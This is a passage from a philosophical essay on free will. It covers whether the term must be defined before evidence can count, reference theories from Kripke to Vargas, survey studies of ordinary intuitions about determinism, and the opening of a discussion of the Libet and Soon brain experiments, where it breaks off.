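Mathematicians also start from undefined terms. Modern geometry doesn't define "point" or "line", but its axioms relate them, and one axiom is that exactly one line passes through any two points. It follows that two different lines can't meet at more than one point, because otherwise two lines would pass through the same pair. The great circles on a globe are the shortest routes over its surface, but any two of them meet at two opposite points, so we can tell without a definition of "line" that they aren't lines in the sense of this axiom.

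Axioms can also be refuted. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, using an axiom which implied that for any condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. If that collection is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is, so Frege's axiom led to a contradiction.

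Agent causation has consequences too. If a person caused her choice in Reid's sense, no earlier event determined it, and she was able to cause a different one. So the primitive has some content, and perfect prediction of people's choices would count against it. But the same consequences follow from theories like Balaguer's, which do without agent causation. Agent causation is supposed to be special because it gives the person control over an undetermined outcome. Its defenders build this control into the primitive, whereas the geometer's theorem about lines follows from something simpler.

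A primitive term can be clear without a definition, as long as other people can tell which cases it covers. Most people can't define "red", but they generally agree that tomatoes are red and cucumbers aren't. A defender of agent causation can give a considered decision as an example and a knee-jerk reflex as a contrast, and she can say clearly that no determined choice qualifies. But suppose two people each make an undetermined choice for reasons of their own, and only one of them agent-causes it. She can't tell us how to find out which one did, or what difference it would make to anything except control. So the term is clear enough for ordinary cases and for determined choices, but not for the undetermined choices it was introduced to explain.

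Van Inwagen gives a reason not to dismiss agent causation as meaningless yet. "Curved space" can also sound like nonsense, because space seems to be what curved things are curved *in*. General relativity, a theory with testable consequences, gave the phrase a meaning. He says it would have had no particular meaning if a science-fiction writer had made it up. Agent causation may likewise turn out to make sense, but it doesn't have a testable theory behind it yet.

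Whether evidence can count against free will therefore depends on which claim someone starts from. Campbell allows it because he treats experience as evidence that may mislead, while Peikoff can't allow it because he thinks that anyone who weighs evidence is already exercising volition. But if no observation could make a claim less probable, none could make it more probable either, so Peikoff can't also count the experience of choosing as evidence for free will. His argument then depends on whether reasoning requires the kind of volition he has in mind, and the timetable example suggests that it doesn't.

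The critics also have a starting point of their own. Logically, earlier events either determined Tom's choice or didn't. But to conclude that an undetermined choice is under nobody's control, critics often also assume that only events can be causes, so that an event not caused by another event has no cause. Reid would deny this, and logic doesn't require it. Campbell therefore had a point when he said that anyone who demands an explanation of a free act in terms of things outside it assumes that determinism is true. But he overstated it, since someone can ask for causes that made the act likely without assuming that they made it inevitable.

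The two starting points are not equally well supported, however. The critic can treat his as a hypothesis that has done well, since looking for earlier events has explained fires, diseases and trips to buy cake. A defender of agent causation can fairly reply that these successes don't include a complete explanation of any difficult human choice. The successes are a good reason to doubt that people are causes in Reid's sense, but they don't show that the idea is contradictory. To show that, the critic would have to derive a contradiction from the idea itself, and he has reached one only by adding a claim about causes that Reid rejects.

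## Whether a word can refer before it is defined

Goldsmiths weighed gold, alloyed it and caught people cheating with it for thousands of years before it could be defined, in the twentieth century, as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. People also talked about water long before they learned, in the 1780s, that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists got the definition of gold by examining gold. The strong form of the demand for a definition would have required them to define gold first, since that demand lets no evidence about a thing count until there are necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

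So the strong form can't hold for everything. Someone could still say it holds for free will, since nobody can put a free choice on a scale.

### The Socratic fallacy

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966 that the demand for a definition rests on a mistake, which he traced to Plato's Socrates. In the *Euthyphro*, a man who is prosecuting his own father for murder tells Socrates that piety is what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he wanted to know what makes all pious acts pious, not to hear one or two examples. Geach thought Socrates was assuming that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that examples therefore don't help you find out what it means. He called this the Socratic fallacy, and argued that we know many things without being able to define the words we use to express them.

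*The Socratic Fallacy*, a paper on Geach's charge, explains why the assumption would be a trap. You can work out what piety is if you know which things are pious, or pick out pious things if you know what piety is, but if you know neither, you have nowhere to start.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato by pointing to his strict idea of knowledge, on which anyone who claims to know something owes an explanation. Nobody can then *know* that an example is genuine before she has a general account, but she may still use examples to look for one. This defence gives little help to someone who wants a definition first. Ruth could tell Ines that she doesn't strictly know that Tom chose freely, but she couldn't tell her to leave Tom out of the discussion.

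Geach's point is easiest to accept when people agree about the examples. Most people who handle gold would sort a tray of rings in much the same way. But a sceptic denies that there are any genuine examples of free will, so Ines can't settle anything by producing one. She needs a reason to think that "free" got its meaning from examples, whatever those examples turn out to be like.

### Pointing at samples

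The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed such a theory in the 1970s. On their account, somebody points at a sample and says, in effect, "Let's call stuff like that gold." Kripke called this an initial baptism. The word then covers whatever has the same underlying nature as the sample, and later speakers inherit it from earlier ones. All of them may be badly wrong about that nature. People once thought whales were fish, and they kept calling them whales after learning otherwise.

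Other words seem to depend on a description. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, explains that such a word refers to whatever fits a crucial set of beliefs, and to nothing if nothing fits. "Phlogiston" was a name for a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. When chemists found that burning things give off no such substance, they concluded that phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, when people stopped believing that anyone had made a pact with Satan, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were harmless.

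Putnam imagined discovering that all the furry things we have been calling cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should conclude that cats are robots, because "cat" refers to whatever those things are. Someone who thinks "cat" means a kind of animal would have to say there were never any cats.

### Flew's examples and van Inwagen's Martians

The British philosopher Antony Flew had applied a similar idea to free will in 1955. Turner (2013) reconstructs his argument in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*. The argument relies on the theory that we learn some words from definitions and others, such as "green", only by being shown examples. Flew thought that we learn "free" the same way as "green".

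Suppose a child hears at a wedding that the groom is marrying of his own free will, and gathers that people say this when a man marries the person he wants to and nobody is making him. If cases like the groom's give the phrase its meaning, the phrase must apply to him, even if determinism is true and his choice was determined. What the child learned about the phrase can't include anything about determinism, because nobody can tell by watching a wedding whether determinism is true. So there are free choices, and determinism does not rule them out.

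Turner notes that philosophers have largely abandoned this theory of language. Flew's argument would also prove that witches existed, since a child in Salem, Massachusetts, in 1692 could have learned the word "witch" from neighbours who pointed at the accused. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Andrew Latham made a bolder claim in 2019, that our judgements about which actions are free cannot be systematically false, given the concept we actually use. Judgements about who was a witch were systematically false, so anyone who agrees with Latham has to explain how the concept of a free action differs from the concept of a witch.

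Van Inwagen attacked Flew's argument in 1983 by imagining that Martians implant a device in every human brain at birth and use it to control everything the person thinks and does. The groom and everyone else who ever served as an example of free choice would then have been under Martian control. By Flew's reasoning their choices would still be free, because a free choice is one like those examples. But if we discovered the devices, we would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely.

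### Heller's robot cats

Mark Heller brought Putnam into the debate in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* (1996), suggesting that "free action" may be a kind term like "cat" or "gold", so that what it applies to can differ from what we have in mind when we use it. Philosophers usually attack a compatibilist definition by describing someone who meets it but doesn't seem free, such as a person controlled by a mad scientist. Heller replies that the example may show only that the definition fails to capture our *concept* of a free action. Our concept of a cat is a concept of an animal, but if cats turned out to be robots, as Putnam imagined, they would still be cats.

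If the samples fix the reference of "free" and determinism is true, the samples were determined actions, so some determined actions are free. Heller recognized that this doesn't show compatibilism is true. If determinism is false, the samples may all have been undetermined, and being undetermined may be part of the nature they share. "Free" would then exclude determined actions, just as "gold" excludes iron pyrites.

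Russell Daw and Torin Alter objected that van Inwagen's Martians cause as much trouble for Heller as for Flew. Martians appear on both sides of this argument, with opposite effects. A cat that Martians control still seems to be a cat, but a groom whom Martians control doesn't seem to be marrying freely. So "free" doesn't work quite like "cat". How something is controlled doesn't affect whether it is a cat, but it is a large part of what we are asking about when we ask whether somebody acted freely.

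### Turner's ideal interpreter

Turner offers a third argument, which doesn't need "free" to be a kind term. He wants to show that free will is *secure* from determinism, by which he means that discovering determinism to be true would give us no reason to doubt that people act freely. The argument has six steps:

1. The way a community uses its words fixes what they mean.
2. To picture this, imagine an ideal interpreter who assigns the meanings. She knows everything about the community except what its words mean, and this includes what people would say in situations that never arise.
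3. She is charitable, so she chooses meanings that make people as truthful, rational and understandable as possible.
4. Ordinary speakers confidently call many actions free.
5. So she has a strong reason to give "free" a meaning that applies to those actions, even if she finds that determinism is true.
6. So if we discovered that determinism is true, we would have reason to think that "free" applies to some determined actions.

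Some people also say that if determinism is true, nobody has ever acted freely, and charity gives the interpreter a reason to read their words so that this claim is true. Turner thinks this reason is outweighed, because other people say the opposite and the interpreter should give confident judgements about cases more weight than philosophical theories. She also has to make sense of the whole community, in which philosophers are a small minority.

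The Martians seem to threaten this argument too, because a charitable interpreter might call Martian-controlled actions free. Turner answers with the case of a table, which we still call solid even though physicists have found empty space in it. The interpreter can count us as right to call it solid. But if we discovered that every object was a thin shell around a vacuum, and that a demon instantly covered each cut we made with a new surface, we would say that nothing had ever been solid.

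The cases differ in how far the facts depart from what we thought solidity was. The empty space in a real table behaves much as we expected filled space to, since the table's mass is evenly spread and forces hold it rigid. The demon's shells are nothing like what we had in mind. So the interpreter weighs our confident use of a word against our general beliefs about the thing. She accepts the use if the two are close enough, and otherwise concludes that the word applies to nothing. Turner thinks Heller could say something similar, by treating a baptism as pointing at a sample with some idea of what it is.

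Turner's reply to van Inwagen therefore needs two premises. The first, which almost everybody will grant, is that Martian control is too far from our idea of freedom for "free" to cover it. The second, on which the reply mainly depends, is that determinism is *not* too far from it.

Turner argues that our idea of freedom developed as people dealt with one another and had to decide whom to blame. It mattered whether someone had been threatened or manipulated, or could respond to reasons, but nobody was thinking about microscopic physics. Turner asks how society would benefit from treating two people differently if they were alike in mind and in everything visible, and differed only in whether microscopic events determined what they did. Pereboom and Kane have argued that being manipulated is not relevantly different from being determined. Turner replies that the interpreter still has a reason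 to treat the two cases differently, because people developed the idea of freedom partly to deal with manipulation.

People once said confidently that whales were fish, and later said they had been wrong. An interpreter who simply made confident statements true would make the correction false. Turner therefore counts what people *would* say if they were better informed as part of how they use a word. The villagers of Salem would presumably have taken back the word "witch" on learning that nobody had made a pact with Satan, which explains why the word can apply to nobody even though people applied it with confidence.

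But if we would stop calling people free on learning that determinism is true, Turner's argument fails, as he recognizes. He doubts that we would, and cites surveys in which about two thirds of people said that somebody in a determined world acted freely, though other surveys suggest the opposite. Even people who say that determinism rules out free will might keep calling people free if they learned that determinism was true. Van Inwagen, a leading incompatibilist, has said that in that case he would give up incompatibilism and keep his belief in free will.

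So Turner's argument doesn't need a definition of free will, but it does depend on knowing which of our beliefs about freedom we would give up first. He acknowledges this, and he claims only that arguments of this kind deserve more attention than they get.

### Whether free actions have a common nature

In *Reference and Free Will*, Deery asks whether free will exists without first asking whether it is compatible with determinism. He argues that "free action" refers, and so free actions exist, if and only if the clearest examples of free action form a natural kind. Plausibly they do, so plausibly free actions exist.

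A natural kind is a group whose members belong together because of what they are like rather than because we choose to group them. Gold is the simplest sort because a single feature, having 79 protons in each atom, makes something gold. Deery has in mind a looser sort, such as orangutans, which share many features because of their common ancestry. An orangutan that lacks one of these features is still an orangutan. In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery says that people choose freely as long as they exercise a cluster of capacities that are connected in the right ways to each other and to the world. He thinks this account also deals with the Martians. Presumably their device would break some of the connections, because what a person did would depend on the Martians' plans rather than her own thinking.

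Many of the examples plausibly have something in common. A man who proposes marriage after months of thought and a woman who turns down a bribe both notice reasons, weigh them and act on the result, and psychologists can study how people do this. But people agree less about which choices are free than about which rings are gold. Many would count answering the telephone without thinking about it as a free choice, but van Inwagen would not. The examples might also turn out to be like jade, which carvers treated as one stone for centuries before it proved to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. What we call free choices might likewise come from several unrelated processes in the brain.

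The more serious doubt is whether a common nature would be enough. McCormick imagines Anne, a healer accused of being a witch, who learned about medicinal plants from generations of other women. If all the accused had been like Anne, they would have had something real in common that a scholar could have studied, but none of them would have been a witch. A sceptic can say the same about free will. Galen Strawson agrees that people can consider their options and pick the one they prefer, but he denies that this makes them free in the sense that matters to him. So Deery has to show that "free" works like "whale" and not like "witch", and finding a natural kind among the examples doesn't show this.

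Free will is harder to point at than a whale, so Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, asks what people first applied the term to. He proposes that it was the *experience* of acting freely. He thinks that people who responded to reasons just as we do, but felt that their actions happened to them, would never have come up with the idea of free will. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome feel this way about the hand that moves by itself. Caruso also argues that the experience of acting freely presents our choices as undetermined and that this is an illusion, so the original naming failed and the term refers to nothing.

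But if people had simply pointed at the experience, "free will" would name a feeling, and nobody doubts that the feeling exists. To conclude that the term refers to nothing, Caruso has to say that it names whatever would make the feeling accurate, and that is a description. McCormick makes much the same objection. She adds that after a failed baptism, people can notice the mistake and attach the old word to something real and closely related. But it is hard to see how this new use could show that the sceptic was wrong about the old one.

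### True in one conversation and false in another

Shaun Nichols thinks we can use the term in both ways. When Strawson says that free will doesn't exist, he uses the term for whatever fits the description "being the ultimate source of one's choices", and nothing does. When someone says that free will isn't what we thought it was, she uses the term as people use "whale", for something real that we have misunderstood. Nichols concludes that both claims can be true. He relies partly on experiments he ran with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, which suggest that people interpret the names of kinds differently in different sentences. He also thinks our practical interests can guide which use we adopt.

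McCormick, who had already criticized this view in *Why we should(n't) be discretionists about free will*, objects that it gives no guidance when a decision depends on the word. In her example, an autocrat called Vlad is on trial for war crimes. Yulia, whose only child died in one of his air strikes, says that he acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers say that nobody is free in the sense needed to deserve punishment. If Nichols is right, both sides may be telling the truth, but the judges still have to reach a verdict. McCormick thinks they should side with Yulia, because protecting victims matters more than sparing wrongdoers harm they may not deserve. In Anne's case, it matters more that no innocent woman is burned, so it is better to say that witches don't exist.

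McCormick is right that the judges can't stop at "both are true", but this is a weak objection to what Nichols says about the word. A judge who understood both uses of "free" could agree with Yulia that Vlad wasn't forced and knew what he was doing, and with his lawyers that he didn't make himself from the ground up. She would still have to decide how to treat him, and choosing one of the uses wouldn't help her. McCormick herself allows that Vlad's punishment may be undeserved in the basic sense. Her argument is about what we owe to victims, and someone could accept it without using the term "free will".

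### What we ought to mean

The American philosopher Manuel Vargas separates what people mean by "free will" from what they ought to mean. He thinks that our ordinary idea includes incompatibilist elements, and that we should give these up and keep the rest, a view called revisionism. *The Revisionist's Guide to Responsibility* (Vargas, 2005) argues that a moderate form of revisionism has advantages over the standard compatibilist and incompatibilist theories. Revisionism is no longer a fringe position, and is one of the four debated in *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues, 2024).

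Revisionism ends up close to compatibilism, but Vargas, a revisionist, admits that he is proposing a change, whereas Hume claimed that everybody had always agreed with him. Vargas answers the complaint that this changes the subject with a comparison, which The Great Ideas (2022) reprints. Somebody in the fourteenth century with a theory of water that predates chemistry would be unreasonable to insist that a chemist who mentions hydrogen and oxygen must be talking about something else.

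The comparison works well for water because the two of them can point at the same cup. It works less well if the sceptic thinks free will was mainly supposed to explain why people deserve to suffer, because phlogiston is then a closer comparison. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they split one because atoms still explained most of what chemists had used them to explain. Whether enough of free will survives to keep the term depends on what we use the idea for.

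Vargas thinks we are justified in praising and blaming people because it helps them become better at recognizing moral reasons and acting on them. On this view, Tom's friends should scold him because scolding helps people learn to return wallets. This gives the revised term a use and makes it fairly easy to show that free will in the revised sense exists, since people clearly can learn to respond to moral reasons. Pereboom, however, could accept nearly all of this and still say that Tom doesn't deserve the scolding in the basic sense. Vargas may have proposed the best use for the term, but that wouldn't show that anyone has the free will the sceptic says we lack.

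### Starting without a definition

People can talk about something they can't define by pointing at samples, but starting an argument about whether the thing exists this way favours the side that says it does. If "free will" refers to whatever the groom had, then the groom had free will, and the sceptic's view is ruled out before the argument starts. Requiring a definition to fit the facts in advance has the same fault.

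People can also refer to a thing by its role. Doctors searched for the cause of cholera before anyone had identified the bacterium, and they could have found that there were several causes, or that what they called cholera was not one disease. Campbell and colleagues report that many philosophers now use "free will" in this way, for whatever control basic desert requires. This doesn't specify what the control consists of, so supporters of the ability and source definitions can both use it, and sceptics can argue that nothing plays the role. It won't suit Vargas or Smart, who don't think that blame has to rest on basic desert, but they can see exactly where they disagree.

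So the strong form of the demand fails for free will as it does for gold, since people can investigate something they have identified only by its role or by a few provisional examples. The weak form, that people must know what would count for or against their claim, is much more plausible. Turner's own argument depends on it, because what "free" applies to depends partly on what would make us take the word back. Ines meets the weak form in part, since she would take back what she said about Tom if she learned that a hypnotist was behind what he did. But if she has no idea whether learning that determinism is true would also make her take it back, no discovery about determinism can yet count for or against what she said.

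## What ordinary speakers mean by free will

Ines may not know whether she would take back what she said about Tom if determinism turned out to be true, but philosophers have readily answered for people like her. Robert Kane writes that most ordinary people start out as incompatibilists. Daniel Dennett writes that when people hold someone responsible, they don't care at all whether he could have done otherwise. Hume, Schlick and C. A. Campbell also appealed to common usage without conducting a survey.

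Unlike a definition of a newly coined term, a definition of what people already have in mind when they blame someone is a factual claim and may be false. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* (2023) distinguishes three views of how much people's judgments about cases matter to the debate. On the weakest, they only decide which side has to argue first. On a stronger view, they are evidence about what free will requires, though other evidence could outweigh them. On the strongest, they settle what the debate is about. Even then, Balaguer would say, we would have learned only what the term "free will" means.

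### Jeremy, Fred and Bill

In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues questioned Florida State University students who had not yet studied free will. They avoided the word "determinism" because other students had taken it to mean things like "the lack of free will". They described a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will ever happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a specific date and time, and he does. Most of the students thought this scenario was impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose it was true anyway. Seventy-six percent said that Jeremy "acts of his own free will" when he robs the bank.

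Only 16 of 21 students gave that answer, and with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 89 percent. But other groups gave similar answers. Sixty-eight percent said that Jeremy acted of his own free will when he saved a child from a fire, and 79 percent when he went jogging. In another group, 83 percent blamed him for the robbery.

In a story close to Tom's, Fred and Barney are identical twins in a world where genes and environment completely cause people's values. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred, adopted by the selfish Jerksons, keeps it, and Barney, adopted by the kindly Kindersons, returns it. Seventy-six percent of 34 students said that both acted of their own free will, though only 60 percent of another group blamed Fred. In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) add the case of Jill, who steals a necklace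 every time the universe starts again from the same conditions. Sixty-six percent said she did it of her own free will.

The students did not clearly favour the ability definition. While 67 percent said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, 62 percent said that he could not have chosen otherwise when he saved the child. With about 20 students in each group, this is only weak evidence that people can call an act free without thinking the person had an alternative.

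Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got a very different result when they surveyed students at the University of Utah. They described Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. For example, if a man named John decides to have French fries, then given the past, he had to decide that. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. When they asked whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 percent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of them, 72 percent said he was fully morally responsible.

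Nichols and Knobe suspected that most people are incompatibilists in theory but that anger at someone like Bill distorts their judgment. To test this, they compared two other men in Universe A. Sixty-four percent of students said that a man who stalks and rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, but only 23 percent said so of a man who cheats on his taxes. This looked like good evidence until other researchers tried to repeat the study. Feltz and Cova pooled the results in *Moral responsibility and free will* (2014) and concluded that beliefs about free will are "largely robust to emotional reactions". According to Cova, the real effect of emotion is far too small to explain the gap between answers to the abstract question and the question about Bill, a gap researchers have found in several countries. He and other colleagues also questioned patients with a form of dementia that blunts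 emotion. The patients gave mostly compatibilist answers, as healthy people did.

### Whether respondents understood the question

Another explanation is that many people misread Universe A. If determinism is true, Tom may still keep the wallet partly because he wants the money. But some respondents may have imagined that what people want and decide makes no difference, so that Tom would have kept the wallet whatever he decided. Researchers call this bypassing. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that nobody would be free in such a world, so when a respondent who imagined one answers "not free", the answer doesn't show whether they think determinism rules out free will.

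Nahmias tested this with two descriptions of a planet called Erta. In one, psychologists have discovered that earlier events completely cause the Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans, which completely cause their decisions. In the other, neuroscientists have discovered the same about processes in the Ertans' brains. Both descriptions are equally deterministic, but 72 percent of respondents said that Ertans could act of their own free will when they read about thoughts, and only 18 percent when they read about brains. Later, Nahmias and Dylan Murray asked people whether decisions in a universe like A have "no effect" on what people end up doing. People who agreed tended to deny free will and responsibility, and their agreement accounted statistically for the differences between scenarios.

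David Rose and Shaun Nichols objected that the causation could run the other way. People might first conclude that nobody in Universe A is free, and then agree with any gloomy statement about how little control its inhabitants have. This order fitted a new set of data better. Cova replied by simulating 200 respondents and generating their answers about free will from their answers about bypassing. When he added enough random error to the bypassing answers, the same kind of analysis picked the wrong order. This is a good reason to distrust the analysis, but it doesn't show that Nahmias and Murray had the order right.

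Gunnar Björnsson asked people whether earlier events cause an action by affecting what the person believes and wants, which is roughly the opposite of bypassing. Yet people who agreed were slightly more likely to agree with the statements about bypassing too. Cova then tested the same kind of statement with a story in which a neuroscientist takes direct control of a man's body and leaves his mind alone. On average, people still leaned towards agreeing, although the statement was plainly false of this man. Cova concludes that the statement doesn't measure what Björnsson intended, which seems right. But if people read that statement so loosely, they may have read the statements about bypassing loosely too.

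Respondents can also make the opposite mistake of imagining that people in a deterministic universe could have chosen differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues re-examine two classic studies and argue that this mistake undermines the evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists.

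Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, checked for both mistakes and for a third, fatalism, the idea that an event will happen whatever anyone does or whatever came before. They gave 585 people online either the story of the two universes or the supercomputer story, then asked how far they agreed with four statements expressing one of the mistakes. All 585 had passed the simple check on whether they had read the story. The table gives the percentage whose average answer across the four statements agreed with the mistake.

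| Mistake | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| What people want and believe makes no difference | 91% | 43% |
| It would have happened no matter what | 90% | 67% |
| It could have gone differently after the same past | 57% | 71% |

Overall, 81 percent agreed with at least one mistaken statement, and 70 percent made the mistake on average. The researchers concluded that surveys can't yet show whether common sense is compatibilist.

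Those figures are probably too high, because some of the statements aren't clearly mistakes. One is that it isn't up to John whether he eats fries in Universe A, and an incompatibilist who understood determinism perfectly would agree. Another is that John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused, which Lewis and many other compatibilists believe. Still, people who agreed with the second statement tended to agree with the others in its group. One of those is that his decision could have been different even if everything leading up to it had been exactly the same, which determinism does rule out.

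People who made this last mistake were also much more likely to say that John could have free will. The correlation was 0.81 for Universe A (1 would be a perfect correlation). The researchers interpret this as a sign of incompatibilist thinking, since people seem to call John free because they imagine that his choice was open. But someone who already thinks John is free may agree with any sentence that says he has options, which is the problem that Rose and Nichols raised about bypassing.

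In the same study, only 42 percent denied that people in Universe A could have free will, and 50 percent said they could. Fifty-eight percent said people there could be blameworthy, although 86 percent of the Utah students had said that nobody there could be fully responsible. The new question left out the word "fully", and the respondents were paid online workers rather than students, so it is hard to tell what caused the change. The supercomputer result held up much better, since 76 percent again said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will.

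### In their own words

In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, Monroe and Malle (2009) asked 201 University of Oregon students to "explain in a few lines" what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave usable answers, 65 percent mentioned making a choice or decision, 33 percent mentioned doing what you want, and 29 percent mentioned being free of constraints. Only one student wrote anything that might describe an uncaused cause. Monroe's *Free will without metaphysics* reports the same result from interviews outside the university. *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,596 participants, who likewise understood free will as conscious choice without constraint.

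A short definition of free will can leave out conditions that people take for granted, so it doesn't show that they would call a determined choice free. If you asked people what it means to own a bicycle, most would probably say that you can ride it, lend it or sell it. Few would mention that the seller must not have stolen it, but many would stop saying that you owned it if they found out that he had.

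Monroe and Malle tried to bring out hidden conditions by telling the students that, according to neuroscientists, free will is a false impression and neural impulses cause all our behaviour. Forty-nine percent rejected this, 26 percent accepted it, and the rest wavered. Most of those who argued back said that people do choose, and one wrote that "your neurons don't just fire at will". Monroe and Malle suggest that the students who accepted the claim are probably compatibilists. That is odd, since agreeing that free will is a false impression sounds like scepticism. Monroe and Malle also told the students that the feeling of controlling our actions is an illusion, which is closer to bypassing than to determinism.

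Many people seem to believe that human choices are undetermined. In a study by Nichols, children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar, if everything beforehand was the same. But a belief about free choices need not be part of what "free" means, just as the old belief that whales were fish was not part of what "whale" meant.

### Translation

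Most of these answers come from American students and online workers. *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will* (Nichols, 2011) reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism but give conflicting answers about whether it would undermine responsibility. Asking people elsewhere about free will itself is harder. According to Cova, work by Berniūnas and colleagues in 2021 suggests that some languages have no equivalent of the term.

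The difficulty arises even between English and French. A French speaker would say that Jeremy robbed the bank *de son plein gré*, which means willingly and doesn't contain *libre arbitre*, the philosophers' term for free will. A translator who used the first phrase would be asking whether anybody forced Jeremy, while one who used the second might seem to be asking about metaphysics. The difference is harder to see in English because "of his own free will" contains the term "free will", but people mostly use that phrase too to say that nobody forced him. Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked whether Jeremy acted "of his own free will", but whether people in Universe A could "have free will", which may partly explain why 76 percent said yes about Jeremy and only 50 percent about Universe A.

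Cova avoids the problem by relying on answers about moral responsibility whenever the two kinds of answer differ. People everywhere seem to hold one another responsible, and he defines free will as the control that responsibility requires. That is sensible for his purpose, but it means he has chosen a definition before the survey starts. Someone who defines free will as the ability to do otherwise, as van Inwagen does, could accept all of Cova's results and still deny that they were about free will.

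### Ambiguous, vague or contradictory

Critics find four faults with the term "free will." Meaninglessness is the easiest to rule out, because nearly everyone asked in Oregon could say what free will was, and they largely agreed.

There is some evidence that "free will" is ambiguous in ordinary speech. In one of Cova's stories, Bill badly needs money and accepts a payment to kill a woman. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated his moral responsibility at about 2.2 on average, but his free will at only about 0.6. Their answers about free will were spread about as widely as if people had chosen every point on the scale equally often. Cova thinks some of them used "free will" to mean deciding without any outside pressure. He sets that sense aside because it isn't the one philosophers use, but it is still one of the things English speakers mean. In *Philosophy and the Folk*, Vargas suggests that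 philosophers may have been refining one or the other of two competing strands in ordinary thought.

The charge of contradiction rests mainly on the two majorities in Utah. No student answered both questions in the main experiment, but if the two groups were alike, at least 58 percent (86 + 72 − 100) would have given both answers and so contradicted themselves about Bill. This wouldn't make their concept contradictory, any more than common mistakes about probability make the concept of probability contradictory. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out the conflict to 19 students and made them choose, ten kept the general principle and nine kept the judgment about Bill. If we replace the 86 percent with the 30 percent in the later study who denied that people in Universe A could be blameworthy, the overlap could be as small as 2 percent.

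I think the best explanation of the evidence is that most people have a thin concept of free will, which covers choosing, doing what you want and not being forced, but has no settled rule about determinism. On this view, when a researcher asks about determinism, people work out an answer on the spot, so small changes in the story can change it. This fits with Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), who found that people's blame depends on whether they think a particular person could choose, not on their general belief in free will. But the percentages are also compatible with a population in which some people are firm compatibilists and others are firm incompatibilists. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the same people many scenarios and see whose answers change.

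A thin concept is vague, because determined choices are borderline cases for it. Sanger could tolerate a few borderline drinkers, but if determinism is true, *every* choice is a borderline case. People could still use the term for thieves and hostages without difficulty, but a philosopher could not learn from common usage whether Tom was free.

Surveys also can't show whether anybody has free will. More than 90 percent of the students in Utah thought our universe was more like Universe B, where earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. In the later study only 51 percent thought so, though both groups were asked about the same universe.

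## What experiments show under each definition

Surveys record what people say about choosing, and neuroscientists have recorded what happens in the brain while people choose. Some writers take the brain recordings as proof that free will is an illusion. Ruth's question matters here too, because the same recording can be evidence against one kind of freedom but not another.

### Libet's clock

Before a person moves voluntarily, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of intending to move before or after this build-up starts. Libet (1999) later explained that, on the traditional idea of free will, we would expect the conscious will to come before the build-up, or at least at the same time, and to command the brain.

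Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students, though they could use little of the data from one of them. Each student watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had gone round once, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers averaged the brain recordings from 40 movements at a time, because the build-up of activity before a single movement is too faint to see clearly.

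When the students had not planned their movements, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, and they reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before, an average gap of about 350 milliseconds. In series where they had done some planning, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. To estimate how well people can time things in this way, the researchers also had the students time a faint pulse on the skin. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

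We need more premises to conclude that nobody has free will. Big Questions Online's *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate* identifies two: that only consciously made decisions can be free, and that people always decide the way these participants did. The second is doubtful because the students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, and the researchers had told most of them to let the urge appear on its own. Tom, by contrast, had a reason to keep the wallet and a reason to hand it over, and he knew what they were.

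*The performance of mind*, a 2026 article, points out that the students had also consciously decided to flex their wrists before any of the recordings began, so at most they became aware late of the exact moment. If you decide to get up from the sofa some time in the next minute, the moment when you rise may slightly surprise you, but you still get up because you decided to.

Libet did not think he had disproved free will. He thought people could cancel the movement in the last fraction of a second, and he located free will in this veto. But the decision to cancel could also begin unconsciously, in which case the veto would face the same objection as the movement.

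### Predicting which button

Libet's recordings concern *when* people move. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) examines whether brain activity also reveals *what* people will choose. Volunteers in a brain scanner watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then identified the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed about 22 seconds into each trial on average, and mostly reported deciding within the last second before the press.

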